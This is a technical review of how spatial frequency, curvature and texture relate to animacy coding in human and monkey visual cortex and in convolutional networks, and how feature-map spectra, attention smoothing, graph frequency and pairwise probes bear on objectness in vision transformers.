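Animals tend to be curved and artefacts boxy. A straight edge has all its contrast at one orientation, while a curved outline spreads its contrast over many, so boxy things should have more contrast at horizontal and vertical orientations. The mixture of orientations captures only part of curvature, because straight twigs lying in all directions can have the same mixture as a set of circles, differing only in how neighbouring pieces of contour join.

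Henderson, Tarr and Wehbe (2023), in *Low-level tuning biases in higher visual cortex reflect the semantic informativeness*, measured these associations in 50,000 natural photographs. They used 96 Gabor channels, with 12 orientations and eight frequencies from about 3 to 72 cycles per image. If m(p) is the magnitude of a channel's response at position p, and g is a Gaussian window over part of the image, the feature is

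F = Σ g(p) ln(1 + √m(p)), summed over positions p.

Like first-order scattering coefficients, these features record how much contrast a region has in each band and discard phase. Henderson and colleagues gave each window labels such as "face", "animate" (any person or animal) and "inanimate". For each pair of feature and label, they removed from both whatever the other labels could predict, then correlated what remained.

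Faces and other animate things were associated with lower frequencies and diagonal orientations, especially those about 30 degrees either side of vertical. Buildings were associated with vertical and horizontal orientations, and outdoor scenes with high frequencies. A linear decoder using all 96 features detected animate things more easily in small windows than in large ones, and near the centre of the image than towards its edges.

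This is good evidence of a correlation in photographs, but the correlation may not come entirely from animals' bodies. About half the images contained a person, so "animate" mostly meant "human". A window also received the label if it overlapped the person or animal by as few as 10 pixels, on a grid 425 pixels wide, so many features must include a lot of background.

The same preferences appear in the human brain. Henderson and colleagues used fMRI data from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, and modelled each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the 96 features in one window. Regions that respond to faces and bodies were most sensitive to orientations about 30 degrees from vertical. Sensitivity in the face regions peaked at 1 to 2 cycles per degree, or roughly 8 to 17 cycles per image. The model predicted responses best in V1, the first cortical visual area, and generally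 did worse further along the visual pathway. In the higher areas, AlexNet features predicted responses better than Gabor features did.

A voxel that responds to faces for any reason will seem to prefer whatever frequencies faces contain. To check for this, Henderson and colleagues predicted each voxel's response from 200 category labels, subtracted the prediction, and fitted the Gabor features to what remained. The face regions' preferences hardly changed, so they are not just a by-product of category. In higher areas, however, the Gabor features added only a modest amount to what the labels explained, and the labels still explained a substantial amount that the Gabor features did not. The part that only the labels explain could be an abstract response to category, or a response to curvature or any other visual property that the 96 Gabor features, which omit phase, don't capture.

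### Frequency preferences of monkey neurons

Toosi, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex*, recorded from 266 single neurons in two monkeys. The neurons were in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the ventral stream. The monkeys saw 15 pictures in original and phase-scrambled versions, each unfiltered and in five frequency bands, for a total of 180 images. Six of the pictures were faces and three were other objects. The other six were chosen from 155 candidates because they had evoked the strongest responses from the neurons. The analysis compared faces with non-faces, which is a narrower distinction than animacy, since a hand or a headless body is also animate.

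Toosi and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to each neuron's responses to the scrambled images across the five bands, which gave a frequency profile that did not depend on any recognisable object. They then measured how well neurons with the same profile separated faces from scrambled images. Neurons that preferred high frequencies scored 0.89 on the separability index, those that preferred low frequencies scored 0.58, and those whose responses peaked or dipped in the middle bands scored 0.07.

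The high-frequency group contained only about 6% of the neurons, roughly 16 cells. Six neurons in this group had a significant preference for faces, compared with 13 in the low-frequency group. Face coding therefore isn't tied to one end of the spectrum. These results are compatible with the low-frequency preference of human face regions, where each voxel averages over many neurons.

How well a neuron distinguishes frequency bands is separate from which band it prefers. Across single neurons, accuracy at identifying the band was unrelated to accuracy at identifying faces (a correlation of 0.02). But when Toosi and colleagues sorted the neurons by frequency accuracy and put them in groups of 20, the correlation between frequency accuracy and the group's face accuracy was 0.66. The significance they report is consistent with about 247 groups, the number produced by sliding a window of 20 along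 266 neurons. If they formed the groups this way, neighbouring groups share 19 of their 20 neurons, and the evidence is closer to what 13 separate groups would provide.

In the first part of the response, scrambled images raised average firing from 23.4 to 26.3 spikes per second, compared with 28.8 for non-faces and 30.5 for faces. Scrambling keeps the amplitudes, so the weaker response to scrambled images suggests that the arrangement of light and dark also matters. However, the scrambled average may also include filtered images, whose lower contrast would weaken the response.

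In networks, frequency preference did not predict category coding. Toosi and colleagues applied the same analysis to the last four layers of nine convolutional architectures. In eight of the nine trained networks, a linear classifier identified an image's frequency band with 77% to 96% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. Much of this information does not require training, since a ResNet-18 with random weights reached 94%, compared with 96% after training. Units in the networks had frequency profiles like those of the monkey neurons, but a unit's profile predicted how well it separated faces from other objects no better than chance.

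### Texforms in the visual cortex

Correlations like these cannot show whether image statistics are enough to evoke the response to animals. Long, Yu and Konkle (2018), in *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, tested this with "texforms", images made with a texture synthesis algorithm that matches wavelet statistics region by region. A texform of a bear would keep the texture of the fur and the rough position of the body, but not the clear contours and three-dimensional shape that people use to recognise the animal.

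Texforms were enough to evoke the large-scale division between animals and objects along the whole human ventral stream. Measures of curvature and the intermediate layers of a convolutional network both predicted the response patterns well. Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* that curvature tuning accounted for about half the variance in responses to texforms.

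One objection is that texforms still give an impression of animacy. Sixty-four people sorted them into animals and objects with better than chance accuracy, although they could not have named the things depicted. The cortex might therefore respond to a guess from a later stage of processing, not to the statistics themselves.

Kramer and colleagues provide evidence from monkeys against the idea that this information comes back from later visual areas. They recorded from a few dozen neurons at a time in V1 and in V4, an intermediate visual area, and decoded animacy from the responses to both original images and texforms. If the information came from later areas, it should build up over the course of the response, but the first 100 milliseconds were as informative as the later part. The result is limited to V1 and V4 in monkeys, and human fMRI is too slow for a comparable test.

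The same experiment shows that texforms lose some of the information in the original images. Decoders trained on originals still worked on texforms, and the reverse, but less well than decoders trained and tested on the same kind of image. The conference abstract *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization* reports a similar loss in people. Coarse categories could be decoded from cortical responses to simple texture versions of images, but less accurately than from responses to the originals.

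Texforms preserve relations between wavelet responses at different scales, and roughly where each texture was in the image. A list of amplitudes includes neither, so results with texforms don't show that an image's frequency content is sufficient to predict animacy. Janini and Cichy's phrase for what texforms retain, "second-order spatial frequency statistics", should be read as including both kinds of information.

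### Texforms in networks

Doshi and Konkle asked whether the features of AlexNet produce a similar large-scale division. They took the 4,096 numbers in the network's second-to-last layer and arranged them on a self-organising map, a flat grid of 20 by 20 units. Each map unit i has a vector w_i of 4,096 weights. For each training image, with feature vector x, the algorithm finds the unit b whose weights are closest to x and then moves that unit and its neighbours towards the image:

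w_i ← w_i + η h(i, b)(x − w_i).

Here η is the step size, and h decreases with the distance between units i and b on the grid. After many images, nearby units respond to similar things. Doshi and Konkle used 50,000 ImageNet photographs and left AlexNet's own weights unchanged.

When tested with pictures of 120 animals and 120 objects, large areas of the map responded more strongly to one category or the other. No such areas appeared when the map used raw pixels or features from an untrained AlexNet. A separate set of grey images included 60 animals, 60 objects and a texform of each. Preferences for animals or objects in the texforms correlated at 0.93 with those in the originals, and preferences for big or small things correlated at 0.85.

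The figure of 0.93 applies to averages, as a short calculation shows. A map unit's response is the weighted sum w_i · x, so its preference for animals is

w_i · (mean x for animals − mean x for objects).

The preference map depends on a single vector, the difference between two averages. A high correlation means that this vector points in much the same direction for texforms as for originals, as far as the map can show. The correlation would be the same if every preference for texforms were a tenth as strong, and it doesn't show how many individual texforms fall on the wrong side of the animate-inanimate divide. The result therefore supports the claim that the image statistics preserved in texforms are sufficient for the average direction of animacy in AlexNet's features, but not that they are sufficient for the response to each image.

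AlexNet had learned from labels that include many kinds of animal, but labels aren't necessary for these effects. Janini and Cichy found comparable effects in their eight networks, which learned without labels. Units that preferred faces also responded more to texforms of animals than to texforms of big or small objects, and units that preferred scenes responded most to texforms of big objects.

Phase scrambling would test the frequency description more strictly than texforms do. If a layer still separated scrambled animals from scrambled vehicles, amplitudes alone would be enough to separate them. Removing a frequency band would show only whether the separation needs that band. Long and Konkle gave AlexNet originals, silhouettes, texforms and phase-scrambled images in *The role of textural statistics vs. outer contours in deep CNN* (2018), and compared its activations with responses in the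 human cortex. Texture predicted the cortical responses better than the outer contour did, so an animal's curved silhouette is probably not the main source of the effect.

### When an animal and an artefact look alike

Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen, in *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, compared animate and inanimate objects with similar shapes and low-level features, such as a coiled snake and a coiled rope. Parts of the human ventral and lateral temporal cortex still responded more strongly to the animate objects, and other parts to the inanimate ones. This suggests that the response depends on more than image statistics, although the match was not exact.

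Ritchie and Op de Beeck call such a difference a residual categorical effect, meaning an effect of category that remains after one has accounted for visual features. A common way to look for one is to compare every pair of images i and j and fit

D_brain(i, j) = a + b D_visual(i, j) + c D_category(i, j),

where D_brain and D_visual measure how different the two brain responses and the two images are, and D_category is 0 for images of the same category and 1 otherwise. A positive c is a residual effect. It counts against an explanation by the features in D_visual, but another feature could still be responsible. Suppose a region responds only to curvature, and D_visual includes only frequency. If the animals are more curved than the artefacts, c will be positive even though the region has no interest in animacy as such. Matched shapes reduce this problem without removing it, because a snake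 and a rope still differ in surface and in small details such as eyes.

Bracci (2019) separated appearance from category with objects that look like animals, such as a mug shaped like a cow. The human ventral cortex represented these lookalikes as animate, even when participants had to report them as inanimate. Its response evidently depends more on an object's appearance than on knowledge of what the object is. This doesn't show that the cortex is responding to local statistics, since a cow-shaped mug resembles a cow in its overall shape and parts as well as in its curves.

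The networks in the same study grouped the lookalikes with the inanimate objects, although they had not been trained on animacy. This could mean they represent animacy more abstractly than the cortex does. A simpler possibility is that they rely on surface cues, since a cow-shaped mug has glaze where a cow has hide. This explanation is plausible because many ImageNet-trained networks classify images by texture when texture and shape conflict. Testing it would require lookalikes with realistic fur or skin.

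Evidence also suggests that perceived agency, the capacity to think and feel, contributes to the graded response to animals in the human cortex. The evidence comes from a set of 12 animals in which agency was unrelated to how easily each could be recognized as an animal by its appearance. The two properties affected different parts of the visual cortex, which an account based only on appearance would not predict.

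### Curvature, size and animacy as separate dimensions

Because curvature, texture and animacy vary together in photographs, the most useful experiments vary one while holding others constant. Janini and Cichy tested several such features in the same 32 people and the same eight networks, using 5,152 images in 40 conditions. In the brain, they focused on the fusiform face area, which responds more strongly to faces, and the parahippocampal place area, which responds more strongly to scenes. The table gives the results for the face area and for the networks' face-selective units.

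| Stronger response to | Human fusiform face area | Face-selective units in eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| Curved textures than boxy ones | Yes | Yes, in all eight |
| Round objects than boxy ones | Yes | Yes, in all eight |
| Animals than big or small objects | Yes | Yes |
| Animal texforms than object texforms | Yes | Yes |
| Animal faces than objects | Yes | Yes |
| Cartoon faces than objects | Yes | In one; the reverse in four |
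| Eyes alone than objects | Yes | In four; the reverse in three |

The round and boxy objects included chairs, which are inanimate, so curvature can shift the response in both the brain and the networks without any change in animacy. This doesn't happen with every kind of image, since the face area showed no significant preference between simple arrays of circles and diamonds.

The face area responded more to cartoon faces than to objects, even though cartoon faces lack the texture of skin, so natural texture cannot explain that response. The networks mostly did not show this preference, so their face units seem to depend more on surface detail, although they did respond to objects that happen to look like faces.

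The battery has no condition that varies spatial frequency alone, but one comparison comes close. Janini and Cichy showed faces, scenes and objects at full size and at a third of that size, and the reduction raises every frequency in the picture by about 1.6 octaves in cycles per image. The face area preferred faces to objects at both sizes, and category affected its response more than size did. The networks' face units also preferred faces at both sizes, but category had the larger effect in only four of the eight networks. A fixed band in cycles per image therefore describes the face area's preference poorly, and that of some of the networks somewhat better. However, the small pictures had a wide grey border, which may also have affected the networks.

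The conference abstract *Spikiness and inanimacy mediate tool representation in the human occipitotemporal cortex* (Hu, Chun and Xu, 2026) treats shape and animacy as separate dimensions. It reports regions of the human cortex that prefer spiky objects to stubby ones whether or not the objects are animate, and regions that prefer animate or inanimate objects whether or not the objects are spiky. Spikiness is only one property of shape, and the second group of regions could still be responding to curvature or texture. Separating those possibilities would require images in which frequency content, curvature and texture each vary independently of animacy.

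## Objectness and the frequency content of transformer feature maps

A vision transformer starts with a grid of patch tokens, often 14 by 14, and has no component that represents an object, so any grouping into objects has to develop as the tokens exchange information across layers. When the grouping works, the tokens on a dog resemble one another and differ from those on the grass around it. The feature map then consists of a few flat regions and contains mostly low frequencies, while a noisy map contains more high ones. The spectrum of a feature map therefore seems to be a promising but imperfect description of objectness. A map can also be flat because it has lost all detail, and an object visible only in pieces can produce a map that varies quickly.

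### Why attention smooths tokens

Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens:

SA(X) = A X W_V, with A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d).

X holds one token per row, and W_V is a learned matrix. Q and K are two learned projections of the tokens into vectors of length d, and the products of these vectors measure how relevant each token is to every other token. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1 in each row of A. Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel.

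An average can't lie outside the range of the values that go into it, so attention tends to make tokens more similar. Suppose each layer moves every token halfway to the mean of all tokens. If the mean is 6, tokens with values 10 and 2 become 8 and 4, then 7 and 5, then 6.5 and 5.5. The mean doesn't change, but after three layers the differences between tokens are one eighth of their original size.

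*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proves that attention is a low-pass filter whatever its weights are, meaning that repeating it makes everything in a feature map except the mean vanish relative to the mean. An attention matrix has positive weights and rows that add up to 1, so it leaves a constant map unchanged, and applying it repeatedly drives any other map toward a constant one. The result also holds when every layer has a different attention matrix.

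The proof separates the mean from all other frequencies, so the term "low-pass" is misleading here. Even a gradual change from the left of the image to the right counts as high-frequency. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (Lee, Hur and colleagues, 2025) explicitly defines the high-frequency part as the tokens minus their mean. Shuffling the tokens' positions would leave that quantity unchanged but change the spatial spectrum. In the halfway example, a pattern of 1 cycle across the grid and a pattern of 7 cycles both shrink to one eighth.

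Attention could even favour the finest pattern. Suppose each token in a row of 14 attends almost entirely to itself and every second token from it. A map that alternates from one token to the next passes through nearly unchanged, while patterns of 1 to 6 cycles average out to almost nothing. The theorem still applies, because the small remaining weights would eventually make the map constant, but that may take more than the few dozen layers of a real network.

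For a single layer, the guarantee is weaker. Let H(X) be the tokens minus their mean, n the number of tokens and α the size of the largest score before the softmax. Wang and colleagues show that

‖H(SA(X))‖ ≤ √(n e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + n − 1)) · ‖W_V‖ · ‖H(X)‖.

With 196 tokens and α = 1, the square root is about 2.7. The bound then guarantees a decrease only if ‖W_V‖, the largest factor by which W_V can stretch a vector, is below about 0.37.

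The rest of the transformer also counteracts smoothing. Each block adds the output of attention to its input, which in the halfway example doubles the mean and makes the differences one and a half times as large. After three layers, the differences relative to the mean are 42% of their original size instead of 12.5%. The block then applies an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. It can magnify the differences between tokens, though it can't average them. For example, max(0, 10(x − 1)) turns values of 0.9 and 1.1 into 0 and 1.

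Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, measured these effects in trained networks. They Fourier-transformed the feature maps after each step and compared the log amplitude at the highest frequency with that at frequency zero. Attention almost always weakened the high frequencies and MLPs strengthened them, except in the early layers, where attention strengthened them too. Because the comparison is with frequency zero, moving each position's features halfway toward the average over all positions would also lower this measure, even though it shrinks coarse and fine patterns equally.

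Park and Kim also added noise to the input images and found that low-frequency noise harmed the transformer more, while high-frequency noise harmed a ResNet more. They take this as a sign that attention favours shape, but shape isn't the same as low image frequencies.

Lee and colleagues sort individual tokens into "high-frequency" and "low-frequency" ones, although a single token has no spatial frequency. They score each token by the average attention it receives from all tokens, minus a constant, so the "high-frequency" tokens are the ones that receive the most attention. Adding noise to these tokens reduced accuracy more than adding noise to the others. This result is useful for deciding which tokens to drop, but it has little to do with fine detail.

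### Rising frequencies in supervised transformers

DINO is a transformer trained without labels to match its outputs for different views of the same image. Its tokens and attention maps often follow the outlines of objects. Transformers trained with labels classify photographs well, but their maps look noisier. In *Spec2R*, Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this noise and tried to remove it.

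For each image, they find the three directions in which the final layer's tokens vary most. Projecting the tokens of every block onto these directions gives three maps per block. They Fourier-transform each map, leave out frequency zero and sort the rest into 12 rings. The radial moment is

μ = Σ r P(r), summed over the rings,

where P(r) is the average amplitude in a ring, rescaled so that the 12 values add up to 1. The frequency r runs from 0 to 1, and 1 stands for a checkerboard that alternates from each token to the next. A map of pure noise has a μ of about 0.5.

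This measure suits the question better than a comparison with the mean. Halfway mixing shrinks all the patterns equally, so it leaves μ unchanged. A fall in μ therefore means that coarse patterns have become stronger relative to fine ones.

In DINO, μ fell over roughly the first seven of the 12 blocks and then stayed level or fell slightly. In DeiT-III, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, μ rose. Attention lowered μ or barely changed it in both networks. The rise in DeiT-III came from its MLPs, especially in blocks 5 to 8. Wróbel and colleagues found the same pattern in two other supervised transformers: DeiT-Distilled, which was also trained on the predictions of a convolutional network, and FlexiViT, which was trained with patches of varying size.

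The directions come from the final layer, so if noise dominates that layer, the measurement follows noisy directions back through the network and misses a clean map of the object in any other direction. Normalising the spectrum discards the strength of a map, so a faint pattern in an early block affects μ as much as a strong one in a later block.

To reduce the noise, Wróbel and colleagues fine-tuned the supervised networks with a penalty on every increase in μ from one block to the next:

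L = ⅓ Σ max(0, μ_i − μ_(i−1)), summed over the blocks i and the three maps.

The penalty applies only to increases. The method treats the earlier block's value as fixed, so the network can't avoid the penalty by making that block noisier. A second term keeps the mixture of orientations similar from block to block, and a third keeps the network's outputs close to those of the original. Only the MLPs and the final classifier change. Fine-tuning takes about 1,300 steps of 64 images, or roughly 7% of one pass through ImageNet.

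One test of the result used attention maps from the CLS token, an extra token that collects information for classification. For each layer, it took the head that agreed best with the object's true location and measured the share of that head's attention inside the object's box. Another test measured overlap with object masks, calculated as the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. For object discovery, the TokenCut method drew a box from the tokens alone, and the box counted as correct if its overlap with the true one was at least 50%.

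| Network | Attention inside object boxes, final layer | Overlap with object masks, final layer | Objects found, VOC07 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 78.9% | 31.0% | 57.4% | Not reported |
| DeiT-III | 66.1% | 17.0% | 21.2% | 83.8% |
| DeiT-III, fine-tuned | 85.8% | 40.2% | 35.7% | 83.4% |
| DeiT-Distilled | 64.2% | 14.7% | 52.6% | 83.4% |
| DeiT-Distilled, fine-tuned | 79.4% | 33.3% | 54.4% | 83.3% |
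| FlexiViT | 65.4% | 21.7% | 11.1% | 84.4% |
| FlexiViT, fine-tuned | 74.8% | 37.6% | 41.0% | 84.1% |

The improvements are large for such a brief intervention, particularly since the attention weights didn't change. The scores for attention inside boxes need careful interpretation, because objects fill much of many ImageNet photographs. In DeiT-III's first block, the best head already put 61.3% of its attention inside the box, so the final layer's 66.1% before fine-tuning was hardly better. The rise to 85.8% after fine-tuning is still substantial. Fine-tuning also made the networks more resistant to small adversarial changes. For pixel changes of up to 0.3/255, DeiT-III's accuracy rose from 17.8% to 41.5%, although at 1/255 it was still only 1.8%.

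Results for different strengths of the penalty support a role for frequency, but they don't support the simple rule that lower is better.

| Weight of the frequency penalty, DeiT-III | Attention inside object boxes | Overlap with object masks | Objects found, VOC07 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 71.7% | 21.1% | 34.9% | 83.7% |
| Ten times higher | 85.8% | 40.2% | 35.7% | 83.4% |
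| One hundred times higher | 81.5% | 42.1% | 17.6% | 71.7% |

Even the weakest penalty produced nearly all of the gain in object discovery, though attention improved only modestly. The strongest penalty reduced discovery below its original level. Too much smoothing may remove the variation a map needs to mark where an object ends. But the strongest penalty also badly damaged classification, so the network may instead have lost much of what it had learned.

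The attention maps of the original DeiT-III are harder to reconcile with the idea that high frequencies destroy objectness. Their overlap with object masks rose from 34.8% in block 5 to 43.8% in block 8, even as the MLPs in those blocks added high frequencies. DINO's best layer reached only 39.2%. DeiT-III's attention maps evidently matched the objects by the middle of the network and stopped doing so only in later blocks. Fine-tuning seems to preserve information about object location up to the final layer more than it creates it.

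### The case of DeiT-Distilled

Before fine-tuning, DeiT-Distilled found 52.6% of the objects, not far behind DINO, even though its frequencies also rose through its MLPs. DeiT-III found 21.2% and FlexiViT 11.1%. So a rise in frequency can't be enough by itself to ruin object discovery. The size of the rise might matter, but Wróbel and colleagues don't relate it to the scores across networks, and a comparison of only three supervised networks would be weak.

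The convolutional teacher is an obvious difference. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with and without such a teacher. The teacher raised its ImageNet accuracy from 82.0% to 83.6%, mainly by improving its use of high frequencies in the image. But fine detail in an image can still produce a smooth feature map. The teacher may have helped DeiT-Distilled in this way, but Bai and colleagues didn't test object discovery.

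Another possible explanation is that the radial moment covers only the three strongest directions, whereas TokenCut compares whole tokens. If DeiT-Distilled's noise occupies a few directions and object information occupies many, the similarities between its tokens could still follow the object. The attention scores fit this idea. The three supervised networks differ little in how much attention falls inside object boxes (64% to 66%), yet their discovery scores range from 11% to 53%. DeiT-Distilled has the lowest attention score and by far the best discovery score, so the quality of attention maps and the similarity of tokens must be partly separate properties. Measuring the frequencies of many more directions and removing the noisy ones before running TokenCut would test this explanation.

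### Reading image frequencies from a network

Feature-map spectra describe variation between tokens, but a network can also encode image frequencies inside the tokens. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) measured how well a linear probe, a linear model trained on frozen activations, could recover this information from CLIP and DINOv2. They converted 10,000 photographs to greyscale, divided each image's spectrum into 12 bands and computed the share of the power in each band. The probe predicted these shares from a single vector per image. They report the correlation between predicted and true shares on new images. The table gives the average correlation over the bands for ImageNet.

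| Encoder | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Kitessa and Zhao attribute the low starting point to the small size of the patches, each of which shows nothing of distant regions. Averaging explains it at least as well. The first layer multiplies each patch p by the same matrix W, and the probe receives the average over all patches:

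average of W p = W (average of p).

The result depends only on the average patch. With 14-pixel patches, the image is 16 patches across, so a horizontal or vertical grating remains after averaging only if its frequency is a multiple of 16 cycles per image. At 20 cycles, for example, the stripes fall at different points in successive patches and cancel out.

A linear probe couldn't recover the energy of even the surviving gratings. Reversing an image's contrast leaves its band energies almost unchanged but flips the sign of the average patch's deviation from plain grey. If the probe predicts extra energy for an image, it must therefore predict a deficit for the contrast-reversed copy. A linear probe on a linear average can succeed only through accidental regularities, such as a tendency for bright photographs to have smooth skies, so the first-layer score gives almost no information about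 how much frequency information the individual patches contain. Squaring or rectifying the patch outputs before averaging, much as a scattering transform takes the modulus first, would give a fairer starting point.

Mean brightness may also explain why the lowest band was much easier to predict than the next one. Before the Fourier transform, the method multiplies each image by a window that fades to black at the borders. A uniformly grey image then becomes a broad hump with power at one cycle per image, which lies in the lowest band. Kitessa and Zhao don't mention subtracting the mean first. Without that step, brighter images have more power in the lowest band, and a linear average can easily measure brightness.

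The high scores in the middle layers are more informative, because several nonlinear steps separate these layers from the image. The highest band starts at about 104 cycles per image, but a 16 by 16 feature map can hold at most 8 cycles along either axis. Information about fine detail must therefore be in the token values, not in how quickly they vary across the grid. This information could still be indirect, since a network that recognises a beach can estimate the spectrum from what is typical of beach photographs.

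The later decline also has different causes in the two families. CLIP's last step projects its vector into a space shared with text, and random projections to the same size lost about as much information. For DINOv2, the last two columns compare the average of the patch tokens with the CLS token from the same layer, so the drop from 0.60 to 0.51 doesn't mean that the patch tokens lost information.

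### Similar spectra for very different images

If the feature-map spectrum described what a network has detected, it would change with the image. Cui, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HAFI-VLM*, examined three large encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labels. They used six benchmarks, with images ranging from textures to scenes containing text. At each layer, they averaged the spectral power across all channels and calculated the share in the low, middle and high frequency bands.

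Although the input images had very different spectra, the curves showing these shares from layer to layer were nearly the same for every benchmark within each encoder. The curves differed clearly between the three encoders. Training all of an encoder's weights to answer questions about text in images changed its curve only slightly.

Such a curve is much more useful for identifying the encoder than the image. If textures and street signs produce the same curve, we can't use it to tell which was in view, let alone which tokens belonged to the sign. This fits the results of Wróbel and colleagues, who found characteristic differences between networks and needed an explicit penalty to change them.

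Averaging across channels explains part of the stability. If one channel has a smooth map and another a noisy map for the first image, and they swap for the second, the average spectrum stays the same even though both channels' spectra have changed. The formula also appears to count frequency zero. If so, a large mean shared by all images could dominate the low band and hide changes at other frequencies. The finding implies that a layer's average spectrum can't be used to identify an image's content, but the spectra of individual channels may still vary with the image.

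Cui and colleagues argue that this rigidity causes vision-language models to miss small details, because the encoder can't adjust to the question. Their method feeds frequency components of the image into the encoder according to the question. On TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, LLaVA-1.5 reached 68.5% accuracy with this method and 64.3% with ordinary fine-tuning in the same setting. The method also adds a second route for image detail and more trainable weights, so the gain doesn't establish that the fixed spectrum caused the model to miss details.

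### Frequency on a graph of similar tokens

An object behind a fence is hard to identify from any spatial spectrum. Suppose that in a row of four tokens, the first and third show a dog and the other two show fence posts. The correct mask for the dog is 1, 0, 1, 0, which alternates as fast as the grid allows. A method that favours low spatial frequencies would choose 1, 1, 0, 0 instead, which splits the row in half.

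Graph frequency replaces distance in the image with similarity between tokens. Let w_ij be the similarity of tokens i and j, and let d_i be the sum of token i's similarities to all the others. For a map y with one value per token, shifted so that Σ d_i y_i = 0, define

λ(y) = Σ w_ij (y_i − y_j)² / Σ d_i y_i²,

where the upper sum counts each pair once. A difference between two similar tokens adds a lot to λ, and a difference between dissimilar tokens adds little. A map has a low graph frequency if similar tokens have similar values, wherever they are in the image. If w links only neighbours in a row, the basic patterns are cosine waves, and λ rises with their ordinary spatial frequency. Spatial frequency is thus the special case in which only adjacent tokens count as similar.

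For the dog and the fence, let similarity be 1 between tokens of the same kind and 0.05 between tokens of different kinds. The two ways of dividing the row then have the following values of λ.

| Division of the four tokens | Links between neighbours only | Links by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and fence (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2.00 | 0.18 |
| Left and right (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 1.91 |

The dog's mask has the highest possible frequency in space, but the lowest on the similarity graph apart from a constant map.

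TokenCut, which dates from 2022, finds objects by looking for this kind of map. It links an image's tokens according to the similarity of their features, then solves

(D − W) y = λ D y,

where W contains the similarities and D has the sums d_i on its diagonal. A constant map always solves the equation with λ = 0. TokenCut takes the solution with the next smallest λ, which varies as slowly as possible on the graph, and divides the tokens into those above and those below its average. It then chooses one group as the object and draws a box. Deep spectral methods, a related family, use several of the slowest solutions to divide an image into more than two regions.

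The same mathematics shows how attention can create object structure by smoothing. Wang and colleagues note that attention and graph networks both smooth because they leave constant maps unchanged. But patterns disappear at different rates. If each layer moves every token halfway to the similarity-weighted average of the others, a pattern with graph frequency λ shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ/2 per layer. After three layers, the distinction between dog and fence keeps 75% of its strength, while that between left and right keeps about 0.01%. Moving every token halfway to one common mean, as in the earlier example, would have reduced both to one eighth. Moderate smoothing can therefore make an object stand out if attention already favours tokens from the same object.

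Graph frequency describes grouping better than spatial frequency does, but it depends on similarities that the network has learned. On a graph built from colour alone, a white dog in snow would be grouped with its background. Low graph frequency indicates that the tokens in a group resemble one another, but not in what respect. The slowest-varying map may also separate sky from ground, with no object on either side. TokenCut needs a further rule to choose between the two groups. Two identical mugs would probably fall into the same group because their tokens are so alike.

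### Whether two patches belong to the same object

Telling the two mugs apart requires information about individual objects. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for it directly. They trained probes on pairs of patch tokens x and y to predict whether both patches belonged to the same object. Their most successful probe computes

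σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b),

where σ turns the result into a probability and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices that reduce each token to fewer numbers before comparing them. The two matrices differ only in the signs of some rows, so the order of the patches doesn't matter.

For DINOv2-Large, this probe was right for 90.2% of pairs. Answering "different" every time would give 72.6%, because most pairs come from different objects.

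| Network | Training | Best accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Images without labels | 90.2% |
| ViT-L | Labelled images | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L | Images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE ViT-L | Reconstructing hidden parts of images | 76.3% |

All four have the transformer architecture, so the weak result for MAE suggests that same-object information depends on the training task.

A linear probe, which scores each token separately and adds the scores, did much worse than the pairwise probe. If tokens from two objects score a and b, pairs from the same object score 2a and 2b, and a mixed pair scores a + b, exactly halfway between them. No threshold can accept both matching pairs and reject the mixed one, so the failure comes from adding the scores and is not evidence about the network. A probe trained on object classes also did worse than the pairwise probe, which suggests that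 the tokens distinguish individual objects as well as classes. In one picture, the pairwise probe separated overlapping deer and matched disconnected parts of the same deer, as in the example of the dog behind the fence.

Li and colleagues also removed the same-object signal from the activations. This reduced performance on later tasks and worked against the training objective, which is better evidence that the network uses the signal than a successful probe alone would be. The signal was spread over many entries of the token instead of sitting in a few channels, so the spectrum of any one feature map would be a poor place to look for it. (Researchers have also used learned dictionaries to separate such mixed signals in DINOv2.)

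Some of the probe's success may come from distance, since neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, grouped same-object pairs by distance and object size. In DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, the average probability that the probe gave to "same object" fell from 0.74 for patches less than 3 steps apart to 0.50 for those more than 22 apart on the largest objects. At a given distance, the size of the object made little difference. A good fit was

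P(d) = a exp(−d/ℓ) + c,

where d is the distance in patches. On the COCO dataset, the length ℓ was about 5.5 patches and the floor c about 0.43. CLIP gave 7.6 and 0.42.

This gives only a rough spatial scale for the same-object signal, because ℓ changed with the type of probe and the way of grouping distances. Singal acknowledges that some decline is expected, since nearby patches have similar features. The floor may be more interesting because it doesn't depend on distance. Interpreting it also requires the probability for patches from different objects at the same distance. A floor of 0.43 would be strong evidence of a same-object signal if that probability were 0.1, but no evidence if it were also 0.43.

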